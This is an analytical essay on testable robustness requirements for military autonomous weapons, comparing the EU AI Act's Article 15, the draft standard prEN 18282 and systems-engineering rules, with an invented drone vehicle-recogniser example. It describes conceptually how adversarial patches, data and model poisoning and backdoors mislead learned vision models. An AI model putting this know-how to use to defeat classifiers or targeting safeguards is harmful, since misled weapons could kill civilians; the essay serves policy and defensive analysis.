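# Civilian AI robustness rules as a model for testable requirements on military autonomy

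## Attacks on AI systems and what makes a requirement testable

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it err, leak information or fail by exploiting how it learns or processes inputs. Examples include sticking a printed pattern on a road sign so that a car's camera system misreads it, and slipping false examples into a model's training data. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk civilian AI to protect against such attacks, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a detailed classification of them. Armed forces that put AI into weapons face the same attacks, but the Act does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes.

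Officials who write or review robustness requirements for autonomous weapons might therefore look to the civilian rules for a model. Those rules help only to the extent that a test can distinguish systems that meet them from systems that don't. Judging this requires some understanding of how the attacks work and what engineers demand of a requirement.

### How an attacker misleads a learned model

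Most software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but a learned model gets its behaviour from examples. In training, an algorithm runs through a large set of examples, commonly images that people have labelled, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then labels images that were not in the set. Nothing in training forces the model to use the features a person would use, so it may rely on any pattern that happened to distinguish one label from another, including patterns that mean nothing to the human eye. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST classification by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), gives this as a possible reason why the attacks work.

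In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters what it receives, so that it gives a wrong output. The altered input is an adversarial example. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal version: for an original input x, an altered input x′ counts as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies x′ and

D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

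where D measures how different the two inputs are and ε is a small limit. The limit is there because a small change should not alter what the thing really is. A stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a stop sign.

Researchers have extended the idea from digital images to physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system miss or misidentify the wearer, and stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. According to the survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), malicious patches can make a vehicle's vision system misclassify or miss an object on the road. Attackers outside the laboratory do not always use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues recount a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial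 examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred the images.

Poisoning attacks target a system during development. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself or with a pre-trained part that a developer takes from a supplier. Some poisoning lowers overall performance, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of exposing it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, and only then gives the wrong answer, and testers cannot try every possible trigger.

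### Faults, break-ins and attacks

Learned models also fail without an attacker. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written by a committee of the US National Academies for the US Air Force, reviews such failures. A model trained without images from freezing weather will be inaccurate in freezing weather. Dirt on a sensor, slow changes in the landscape in satellite images, or even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data far enough from the training set to reduce accuracy. Models are also poor at detecting when an input lies outside what they have learned, so they may give a wrong answer without warning.

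An attacker can mislead an AI system without breaking into a computer. In a conventional cyberattack, the attacker gains access that the owner did not grant, for instance by exploiting a bug or stealing a password. An opponent who changes the look of an object in front of the camera needs no such access, and a fully patched and encrypted system will still process the image. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since a break-in is one way to reach training data or model parameters. The National Academies committee thought that conventional threats frequently outweigh the newer ones and that strong cyber defence is the first line of protection against most adversarial attacks. It added that an opponent kept out by those defences can still use camouflage, concealment and deception. A security certificate for the weapon's computers therefore does not show whether the weapon can withstand these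 methods.

### Two kinds of robustness

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps performing under attack, and non-adversarial robustness is how well it keeps performing under unintended noise, faults and changes in conditions. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of robustness under the AI Act, draws the same distinction and calls the second kind natural robustness.

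The two call for different tests. For weather or sensor noise, a tester can sample conditions at random and take an average. Carlini and colleagues show with a small calculation why that fails against an attacker. Suppose a system fails in one out of every billion random conditions. The chance that a million random trials will hit even one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or just under 0.1 per cent. A tester would almost certainly conclude that the system never fails. An attacker does not draw at random, though. An attacker searches for the one bad case and then uses it as often as it works.

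Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that chance will not do so either. This evidence holds only for the kinds of change the adversary was free to try. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a training method that protects aerial object detectors, and includes a trial with cars and a printed patch. Under attack, an ordinary detector's confidence that it had found a car fell to 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a detector with conventional additional training and 0.75 for one trained with the new method. With motion blur and no attack, the protected detector did worse than the conventional ones. The researchers suspect that their method had taught it to depend on the features of the car itself, which blur distorts. The National Academies committee found more generally that performance often drops as resistance to attack improves, and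 that nobody understands this trade-off well even on standard test sets.

A requirement must therefore specify the kind of robustness, and a military requirement will normally need both. The National Academies committee uses "robustness" to cover both kinds, so a supplier who has tested only in rain and fog could truthfully claim to have tested for robustness.

### When no person checks the target

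An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. US policy, among others, sets special conditions for such weapons. In an invented example, a small uncrewed aircraft carries a camera and a warhead, and an operator activates it over a defined area. An onboard vehicle recogniser, which is a learned model, labels each vehicle in the camera's view as military, civilian or uncertain. The weapon may engage only vehicles labelled "military". The developer built the recogniser from a general image model that another company had pre-trained, and trained it further on the developer's own aerial photographs.

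An opponent can attack this recogniser by evasion, using the surface and surroundings of the vehicles below, or by poisoning, using the photographs or the supplier's model. It might want to protect its own forces by making the recogniser label military vehicles as civilian or uncertain, so that the weapon fails at its task. It might also want to discredit the other side by making the recogniser label civilian vehicles as military, which could lead the weapon to kill the people inside.

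Without an operator in the loop, a wrong label leads directly to an engagement rather than just giving a person bad advice. Removing the operator also removes a chance to catch the error, since many adversarial examples fool the model but not a person. Someone looking at the image might see a bus where the recogniser reports an armoured carrier. This check is imperfect because people under time pressure also fall for some adversarial examples, as Carlini and colleagues note. The National Academies committee also found that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together is not well understood.

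Errors that an attacker induces can also affect more aircraft than accidents do. Mud on a lens affects one aircraft, but an alteration that works against one aircraft's recogniser will probably work against every aircraft of the type until somebody changes the model, because they all carry the same one. Attackers also have a stronger motive to target military systems. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, but an enemy under attack from autonomous weapons has a strong reason to look for their weaknesses.

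### From "shall be robust" to a sentence that a test can fail

Requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a system must do, has a settled definition of a checkable requirement. The IEEE's recommended practice for software specifications (1998) defines a requirement as verifiable if and only if there exists "some finite cost-effective process with which a person or machine can check" that the product meets it. Requirements such as "works well" and "shall usually happen" are not verifiable, because nobody can define "well" or "usually". An example of a verifiable requirement is that a program shall deliver its output within 20 seconds of an event 60 per cent of the time, and within 30 seconds every time. If no method of checking a requirement exists, the IEEE advises revising or removing it.

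By this standard, "the recogniser shall be robust" is hardly a requirement. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for the agency's engineers, lists "robust" among the unverifiable terms to avoid. The list also includes "appropriate", yet the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness. In its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) also warns against escape clauses such as "so far as is possible", which let a supplier argue afterwards that more was not possible.

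A stricter version of the sentence, such as "The recogniser shall withstand all attacks", is also untestable, because no finite series of tests can establish that no successful attack exists. It resembles another of the IEEE examples of an unverifiable statement, that a program shall never enter an infinite loop. Read literally, the requirement is also impossible to meet, because an attacker with unlimited means can always win, for example by rebuilding a lorry until it looks like a tank to anyone. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that, without a threat model, a scientific claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and at which stage of the system's life. It is also needed to interpret test results, because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, success rates for different kinds of attacker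 cannot be compared.

Joining the general rules for requirements to the threat model gives six things that a testable robustness requirement states:

1. The system and its operating conditions. For the recogniser this means the version of the model, the camera, and the ranges, light and weather in which the requirement applies.
2. The attacks it covers and the attacker's means, in other words the threat model.
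3. The measure, which fixes what the testers count. Tamponi and colleagues call this the question of "robustness of what", as against "robustness to what", which is the business of item 2.
4. The pass level, a number that separates success from failure.
5. The test procedure, including the number of trials, the choice of vehicles and the time and information that the attacking team gets.
6. Who judges the result, what follows from failure, and what triggers a new test.

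Engineers disagree over whether the last two items belong in a requirement. The IEEE practice puts validation criteria and acceptance procedures in separate project documents, on the ground that a specification should describe only the product. INCOSE keeps the requirement sentence short and attaches further information, including the success criteria, the verification method and the organisation responsible. It also defines a requirement as verifiable when someone can verify it "to the approving authority's satisfaction", which assumes that such an authority exists. Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, in *System Requirements Definition*, a reference article for systems engineers, recommend settling the criteria and method while writing the requirement, since this shows early whether anyone can check the requirement.

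For adversarial robustness, the second approach is safer because the result depends so heavily on how hard the testers try. Carlini and colleagues consider a test to be of very limited use if its attacks ignore the defence. A useful test needs adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which such attacks broke 13 published defences. If the test procedure is in a separate document that another office controls, someone can weaken the requirement without changing its text.

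Compare, then, "the recogniser shall be robust" with this:

> The recogniser shall label no more than 4 of 400 civilian vehicles as military, in daylight and clear weather at ranges of 500 to 1,500 metres, after a test team with full knowledge of the recogniser has covered up to 5 per cent of each vehicle's visible surface with printed material.

The numbers are arbitrary, and others might be better. But if the recogniser labels a fifth civilian vehicle "military", it has failed, whatever the supplier thinks. The sentence covers the first four items and part of the fifth. It does not cover poisoning or military vehicles that an opponent has disguised as civilian ones, so each needs its own requirement. A supplier could also fairly ask how many days the test team will have, and whether a failure bars the weapon from service or only sends the recogniser back for more training. Under the INCOSE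 scheme, the answers go into the information attached to the sentence, and the buyer has to settle them before the first trial.

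## What the EU AI Act requires, and how standards are meant to make it measurable

The AI Act's main rules on robustness are in Article 15, which also covers accuracy and cybersecurity. They apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop the systems and put them on the market under their own names. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, border control and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 15* page, part of an online service desk for the Act, gives the full text.

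EU product law traditionally states aims in the statute and leaves the engineering detail to technical standards, and the AI Act follows that pattern. Anyone borrowing from Article 15 therefore has to look at both its wording and the state of the standards that support it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the wording with machine-learning research and finds several terms that lack a definition, a measure or both.

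### "Appropriate" levels, kept up "consistently"

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that it reaches an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and performs consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. "Appropriate" is on NASA's list of unverifiable words, but other articles make it somewhat more specific. Nolte and colleagues point to Article 8, under which providers must take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and to Article 9, which requires continuous risk management but allows for some remaining risk. The provider has to balance the Act's requirements against one another and revisit the balance as technology changes.

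The law stops there because the same sentence has to cover software for schools and software for medical devices, and no single number would suit both. But two competent engineers could weigh all these factors for the vehicle recogniser and reach different limits, one permitting 4 errors in 400 and the other 40. Paragraph 1 would give a reviewer no firm basis for preferring either.

"Consistently" is just as open. Researchers often measure how steady a model is by the variance of its score over time, Nolte and colleagues explain. For n tests with scores m₁ to mₙ and a mean score of m̄,

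variance = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − m̄)².

Suppose one recogniser labels 80 per cent of the test vehicles correctly in each of four quarterly tests, while another scores 95, 65, 95 and 65 per cent. Both average 80 per cent, but the variance is 0 for the first and 225 for the second. Some variation is unavoidable because training and sampling both involve chance, and the Act sets no limit for it. A consistency requirement makes sense only alongside a required level of accuracy, because a recogniser that scored 30 per cent in every test would also have a variance of 0.

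A recogniser whose parameters never change can stay accurate on ordinary images for years, yet lose its resistance to attack as soon as somebody devises a better attack. For adversarial robustness, "consistent" performance would therefore have to mean that the system still passes when retested against current attacks, which paragraph 1 does not make explicit.

The Act does not define "lifecycle" either, and in other places it uses "lifetime", which could mean only the years in operation. According to Nolte and colleagues, providers need not meet the requirements while developing and testing a system, unless they test it in real-world conditions. They add that the word "lifecycle" may still suggest that providers should consider the requirements from the design stage. This ambiguity matters for poisoning, because much of it happens before a system enters service. A clause for a weapon could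 avoid the ambiguity by naming the phases it covers, from collecting the training photographs to the last software update.

### Benchmarks, and the one figure providers must declare

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities, which specialise in measurement. It does not require the Commission to set benchmarks, and it places no obligation on providers. The paragraph refers to measuring accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, although paragraph 1 lists all three. Nolte and colleagues nevertheless read it as covering cybersecurity, and its reference to "any other relevant performance metrics" allows for that.

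Only paragraph 3 of Article 15 requires a provider to produce figures. The instructions for use must declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics. The provider chooses the metrics, and paragraph 3 does not require an equivalent declaration for robustness or cybersecurity. Article 13, which deals with the instructions for use more fully, covers both. Nolte and colleagues cite Article 13 for the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity.

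A buyer could therefore read in the instructions that a recogniser is 97 per cent accurate and learn nothing from that figure about its performance under attack. The National Academies committee found that resistance to attack often comes at the expense of performance, although Nolte and colleagues report that some researchers think a model can have both. Where the trade-off exists, the duty may give a provider who competes on declared accuracy a reason to leave the model less protected.

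A declared figure for robustness would help only if the buyer also specified how to calculate it. Researchers commonly compare accuracy on ordinary test data with accuracy on altered data, and treat a smaller gap as better robustness. If one recogniser's accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent under attack and another's from 60 to 55, the second has the smaller gap (5 points against 15), but the first is right far more often under attack.

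The choice of accuracy metric also matters. In a test with 900 military and 100 civilian vehicles, an attack might cause the recogniser to label 20 more of the civilian vehicles as military. Overall accuracy would drop by only 2 percentage points, but the share of civilian vehicles labelled as military would rise by 20 percentage points. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under some metrics than others, and they list "robustness hacking" among the subjects that need research.

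### Faults in paragraph 4, attackers in paragraph 5

Paragraph 4 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires it to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues match paragraph 4 to non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. They offer this as a simplified model, since the legal terms in both paragraphs also cover other things, such as protection against theft of a model's parameters, which falls under cybersecurity in paragraph 5.

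Copying the Act's vocabulary into a contract could leave a gap, because Article 15 uses "robustness" only for problems that involve no attacker. A contract that required a recogniser "to meet the robustness requirements of Article 15" would arguably cover rain, mud and sensor faults but not printed patterns designed to fool it. Nolte and colleagues recount that the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds counted resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, and a Commission White Paper did much the same in 2020. The Commission's first draft of the Act then moved it to cybersecurity, but Recital 27, in the explanatory part of the Act, still uses the older meaning.

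The two paragraphs also differ in strictness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because faults are mostly within the provider's control and attacks are not. That reasoning is weaker for a weapon, whose buyer expects attacks from the start. Lawyers read "as resilient as possible" as the higher duty, but a systems engineer would delete the phrase as an escape clause. It may well require more effort from the provider, but it gives a tester nothing to measure.

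For meeting paragraph 4, the Act suggests redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. This works well against chance. If each of two cameras fails on one flight in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one flight in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

An attacker can make redundant components fail together. If two cameras feed copies of the same recogniser, a printed pattern visible to both cameras will probably cause the same mistake in each copy. Redundancy that satisfies paragraph 4 may therefore add little protection against the attacks covered by paragraph 5.

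Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a system keeps learning after it enters service, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. A recogniser with fixed parameters falls outside that clause. Nolte and colleagues argue that a fixed model can also change the environment it works in and lose accuracy as a result, and that the provider may have to address this under paragraph 1. A weapon's developer could also create a loop by retraining the recogniser on images collected on earlier flights and labelled by the recogniser itself. If an opponent had fooled it on those flights, its wrong labels would enter the training data.

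### The named attacks and the words "where appropriate"

The last part of paragraph 5 is the most specific in the article. It calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data (data poisoning), attacks on pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to make the model make mistakes (adversarial examples or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Confidentiality attacks try to extract information about the model or its training data.

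The list covers both evasion and poisoning of the recogniser, and the five verbs cover more than prevention. A provider who filters the training data helps prevent poisoning, but still has to consider how to detect it in a finished model and how to respond.

The Act's description of adversarial examples sets no limit on how far an attacker may alter the input. It is therefore broader than the formal definition by Carlini and colleagues, which limits the alteration to a small ε, and it would cover a vehicle half hidden under painted netting. A military drafter may welcome this breadth, but testing cannot begin until someone sets limits on what the attacker may do.

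Article 15 requires all of these measures only "where appropriate". On the Commission's web page, a plain-language summary above the legal text omits that phrase from its sentence on the named attacks. The summary is marked as non-binding, but someone who relied on it would overestimate the duty. Nolte and colleagues think the provision at least requires providers to assess each listed component individually. On that reading, a provider must consider data poisoning but may conclude that no measure is needed. A reviewer can check whether the provider considered it by asking for the record, but Article 15 contains no test for whether the conclusion was sound.

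The scope of the list is also unclear in places. A supplier's employee who slips false labels into the training data is not obviously an "unauthorised third party". "Model flaws" does not describe an attack, and Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart for the term in machine-learning research. They propose to read it as flaws that allow someone to exploit AI-specific weaknesses. Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 calls for both technical and organisational measures. Some of the best protection against poisoning is organisational, such as vetting suppliers and controlling who may edit the training set.

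Another difficulty is that the Act does not define "AI-specific vulnerabilities". Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. A weakness is AI-specific if it would disappear after the swap. A stolen password for the aircraft's data link would still be dangerous, so it is a conventional weakness. A printed pattern that exploits features the model happened to learn would stop working, so that weakness is AI-specific. An inflatable tank might fool both kinds of program, in which case it would not count as AI-specific. A military requirement that copied the term could therefore leave out some long-used forms of deception, such as decoys.

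Article 15 applies to whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component and derive the system's performance from the results. Results for a model and for the whole system can differ considerably. If a weapon engages only after its recogniser has labelled ten successive images "military", a pattern that makes the recogniser mislabel one image in ten may do no harm. A test of the model alone would count those errors, but it would take a test of the complete weapon to show whether they affect its behaviour.

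### How harmonised standards should fill the gap

Shortly before the Act was published in 2024, the law firm Lewis Silkin wrote that it did little to explain the attacks it names or to indicate what might be "appropriate", and referred readers to NIST's report on those attacks. The EU intends to fill this gap with harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, their national members comment and vote on a draft, and the organisations publish the result. If the Commission then accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Providers can also prove compliance in other ways.

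Standards can supply details that Article 15 lacks. Nolte and colleagues note that EU law allows standards to set performance levels, terminology and test methods. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects on which the Commission has requested standards. The original request set a deadline of 30 April 2025.

Such standards are hard to write because they are horizontal, meaning that one text has to serve every sector. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the right tests, metrics and benchmarks depend on the use case, the data and the model. The Commission partly recognises this in its request, which calls for at least a range of technical options from which providers can choose to suit a system's purpose. In late 2025 Tamponi and colleagues found that the planned standards did not yet offer that level of detail, and proposed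 adding further layers of standards for particular contexts. If they are right, even a finished horizontal standard would leave the maker of a vehicle recogniser to work out most of the test.

### The drafts in late 2026

Accuracy and robustness at first shared a draft, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). In February 2026 the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had a final version ready to send to the Commission before public enquiry. The two subjects now have separate projects, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for 18229-2 describes a standard on transparency. The *AI trustworthiness framework* project record at DIN, the German standards institute, lists accuracy as Part 4, and a parallel DIN record lists robustness as Part 5. Both formal projects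 began on 4 August 2026 and are only four months old, though they presumably reuse text from the joint draft.

Little is public about their content. StandICT.eu describes the accuracy part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, and mentions no test or threshold. The DIN record for robustness lists only a title, a start date and the committees responsible. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers providers a non-binding robustness guide to use until the standards are available, but the guide still directs them to the old joint draft.

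The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, which the committee wrote to support paragraph 5, matters more for adversarial robustness and is further along. A 12-week ballot on it opened on 7 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (ISS, 2026), and DIN (2026) took public comments in Germany until 15 July. A data sheet from Luxembourg, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), still listed it as under development that month. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and marks the draft as not harmonised.

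The free sample on that page contains the draft's contents list, scope and many of its definitions, and DIN sells the full text from 149.80 euros. According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The chapter on measures follows paragraph 5 of the Act almost word for word, with sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five listed threats. The definitions settle some of the doubts about the Act's wording. For example, the draft defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits, which is close to the reading Nolte and colleagues proposed. The draft also covers organisational measures, which paragraph 5 does not mention.

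The draft is narrower than the Act on adversarial examples. It defines them as inputs with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input, without stating how small. Painted netting over half a vehicle would hardly qualify, although it could still count as "model evasion", which the draft defines separately and more broadly. A requirement that used only the draft's term "adversarial example" would exclude such netting.

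The chapter on testing has sections on poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. It also has sections on assumptions about what the attacker knows and on acceptance criteria, two points on which Article 15 gives no guidance. The free sample ends before the text of these two sections, but the contents list shows that the whole chapter runs from page 36 to page 39 and that the acceptance criteria share page 39 with the start of the next chapter. That leaves no room for thresholds for different kinds of system, so the section probably requires providers to set and justify their own.

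The draft's introduction also allows a provider to use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided the choice is justified in the technical documentation. This leaves room for judgement where a buyer would want a fixed requirement. The draft offers no guarantee against all possible attacks, since nobody could give one.

Other standards may apply more directly to the recogniser. Portail Qualité lists prEN 18281, a draft on evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems, and ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. ETUC reported that the third part of the ISO/IEC series, on statistical methods, was in its final ballot until 27 April 2026. Statistical methods are better suited to testing robustness against weather and sensor noise than against attackers.

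Progress on the remaining drafts is hard to predict. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up the AI standards. If a draft wins enough votes at the enquiry stage, they skip the final vote, publish it, and deal with the comments in the next version. An objection to the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 could therefore come too late for its first edition. ETUC reported that the draft on quality management, which governs how providers organise their work, failed to win enough votes at enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. It was nonetheless published as EN 18286:2026 by July.

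The Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Article 15, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that these should define the required levels of robustness and cybersecurity. The draft guidelines on which the Commission consulted in May 2026 instead help providers work out whether a system counts as high-risk under Article 6, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains. A provider could learn from them that Article 15 applies, but not how much resistance to attack is enough.

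### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The delay in the standards has already led the EU to amend the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. The regulation's second recital lists the "delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected, along with the late establishment of national authorities and assessment procedures.

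The new dates depend on how a system comes to be classed as high-risk. For stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Mondaq. A European Parliament Research timeline, updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

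*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amending law, explains that the law takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write the same requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028.

As of December 2026, no provider has a legal duty to meet Article 15. Drafters have no enforcement decisions or judgments to show them what "appropriate" means in practice, and will have none for at least another year. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027 as planned, providers of Annex III systems will have nearly eleven months to work with it before the obligations begin. The robustness standard has a tighter schedule, with 16 months between the formal start of the project and the start of the obligations.

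### Article 15 against the six items

The table compares Article 15 with the six elements of a testable robustness requirement. Its last column shows what the public part of the cybersecurity draft would add.

| Item | Article 15 | Public part of prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System and operating conditions | Partial. Measures must suit the "relevant circumstances", but the article names none | Sections on operational context and on operating and deployment circumstances |
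| 2. Attacks and the attacker's means | Strong on attacks, weak on the attacker. It names poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks but sets no limits on knowledge, access or effort | A section on the attacker's knowledge |
| 3. Measure | Weak. Only accuracy needs declared metrics, and the provider chooses them | No metric in the public part |
| 4. Pass level | Weak. "Appropriate", "as resilient as possible" and "resilient" take the place of a number | A section on acceptance criteria, with no number in the public part |
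| 5. Test procedure | None. The Commission is to encourage measurement methodologies | Sections on poisoning, adversarial and red-team testing |
| 6. Judge, consequence and new tests | None in this article. Other parts of the Act deal with assessment and penalties | A section on life-cycle events that trigger tests |

Article 15 names types of attack but does not limit the attacker, and it contains no figure that would settle a dispute over a test result. Suppose that Article 15 applied to the recogniser (it would not if the weapon served only military purposes) and that printed patterns made the recogniser label 200 of 400 civilian vehicles as military. An inspector could argue that the result is not "appropriate" when lives depend on the recogniser. The supplier could reply that the patterns were unrealistically large, that the test team knew too much about the model, and that the state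 of the art offers nothing better.

A supplier who had never considered data poisoning would be in a much weaker position, because paragraph 5 names it and an inspector could ask for the assessment. An inspector can therefore use the article to find a missing defence more easily than a poor one. Whether prEN 18282 will change this depends largely on whether its acceptance criteria require the provider to set a measure and a pass level before testing. An inspector could then hold the provider to a number, even though the provider chose it. If the provider may instead judge the results afterwards, the supplier in the dispute could still call 200 errors acceptable.

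## Whether civilian rules can be carried over to military systems

The maker of the uncrewed aircraft and its vehicle recogniser would have no obligations under Article 15, because Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems that companies sell, or that anyone puts into service or uses, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* states that the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so it covers a private arms manufacturer as well as an army. These guidelines, published in February 2025, are non-binding, according to the *Prohibited practices* page of Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

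### Why the EU left armed forces out

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives the reasons for excluding military systems from the Act. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union reserves national security to the member states. National and common defence policy has special features and its own chapter in the Treaty. It is also subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

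These reasons concern who may make rules for weapons and under which body of law. They have no bearing on whether poisoning or evasion works differently in a weapon, or whether a test designed for a civilian camera would be useless for a military one. A defence ministry may still copy any clause of the Act into its own contracts.

The exclusion in Article 2(3) may also be open to legal challenge. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that it conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court reads security exceptions strictly, and in 2020 it limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, whereas Article 2(3) also covers private companies. Her argument is mainly about surveillance and policing, where national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security. Weapons fall much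 more clearly under national security, so a drafter should not expect a court to apply Article 15 to them.

### How "exclusively" works for a dual-use system

The word "exclusively" matters once the recogniser has a second use. The table applies Recital 24 and the Commission's guidelines to four situations.

| What happens to the recogniser | Does the Act apply? | Who has to ensure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
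| The supplier sells it only as part of the weapon | No | Nobody |
| The army lends it to border guards for a month, on an unarmed aircraft | Yes, to the guards' use | The border guards, before they start |
| The supplier offers the same software to armies and police forces | Yes, though armies may still use it for military purposes outside the Act | The supplier |
| An army buys a civilian version and builds it into a weapon | Not to the army's use | Nobody for the weapon, the supplier for civilian sales |

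Even where the Act applies, Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas in which a stand-alone system can count as high-risk, and explains that whether it does depends on its intended purpose. Border control is one of the eight, so the guards' use might qualify, depending on what they want the recogniser to do. If the army lent the aircraft to a town that wanted to count parked cars, the Act would apply but Article 15 probably would not.

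The border guards would need to know where the training photographs came from and how the recogniser had performed under attack, but the army might never have collected that information or might refuse to release it. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that by the time a military system reaches civilian use, regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data and trained the model.

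An army that builds the civilian version of a software product into a weapon may receive thorough evidence with it, but the supplier will have gathered that evidence for a civilian purpose.

### Legal force, structure and vocabulary

Carrying civilian rules over to weapons can mean borrowing their legal force, their structure or their vocabulary. Legal force is a binding duty on the supplier, backed by inspections and penalties. Structure is the order of work the rules impose, such as listing attacks, assessing risks, choosing metrics, testing and keeping records. Vocabulary is the set of defined terms, such as "data poisoning" and "adversarial examples".

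The public dispute about the exclusion mostly concerns legal force. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University told Besliu that the exclusion leaves military AI "largely outside regulation", and Ajanovic wants prohibitions, safeguards and oversight for military systems. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence suppliers already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX remained sceptical, because military systems change constantly and somebody would have to keep checking them against civilian requirements.

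Gambula has a point, since a ministry can refuse to buy a weapon that fails its standards. But compulsory standards protect against printed patterns only if they cover such attacks in testable terms, and extending Article 15 to weapons would not supply those terms. The structure and vocabulary of the civilian rules are therefore more useful to someone drafting a military requirement than their legal force, since a contract can make the requirement binding.

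### Arguments for borrowing

Military and civilian systems use the same kinds of model, and these have the same weaknesses. A backdoor in the recogniser's pre-trained model, for example, could end up in a traffic camera as well as in the weapon. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper from the EU body that supports defence cooperation, relies on this similarity throughout. Its risk annex takes the definition of an adversarial example from an international software-testing standard and applies it to military AI.

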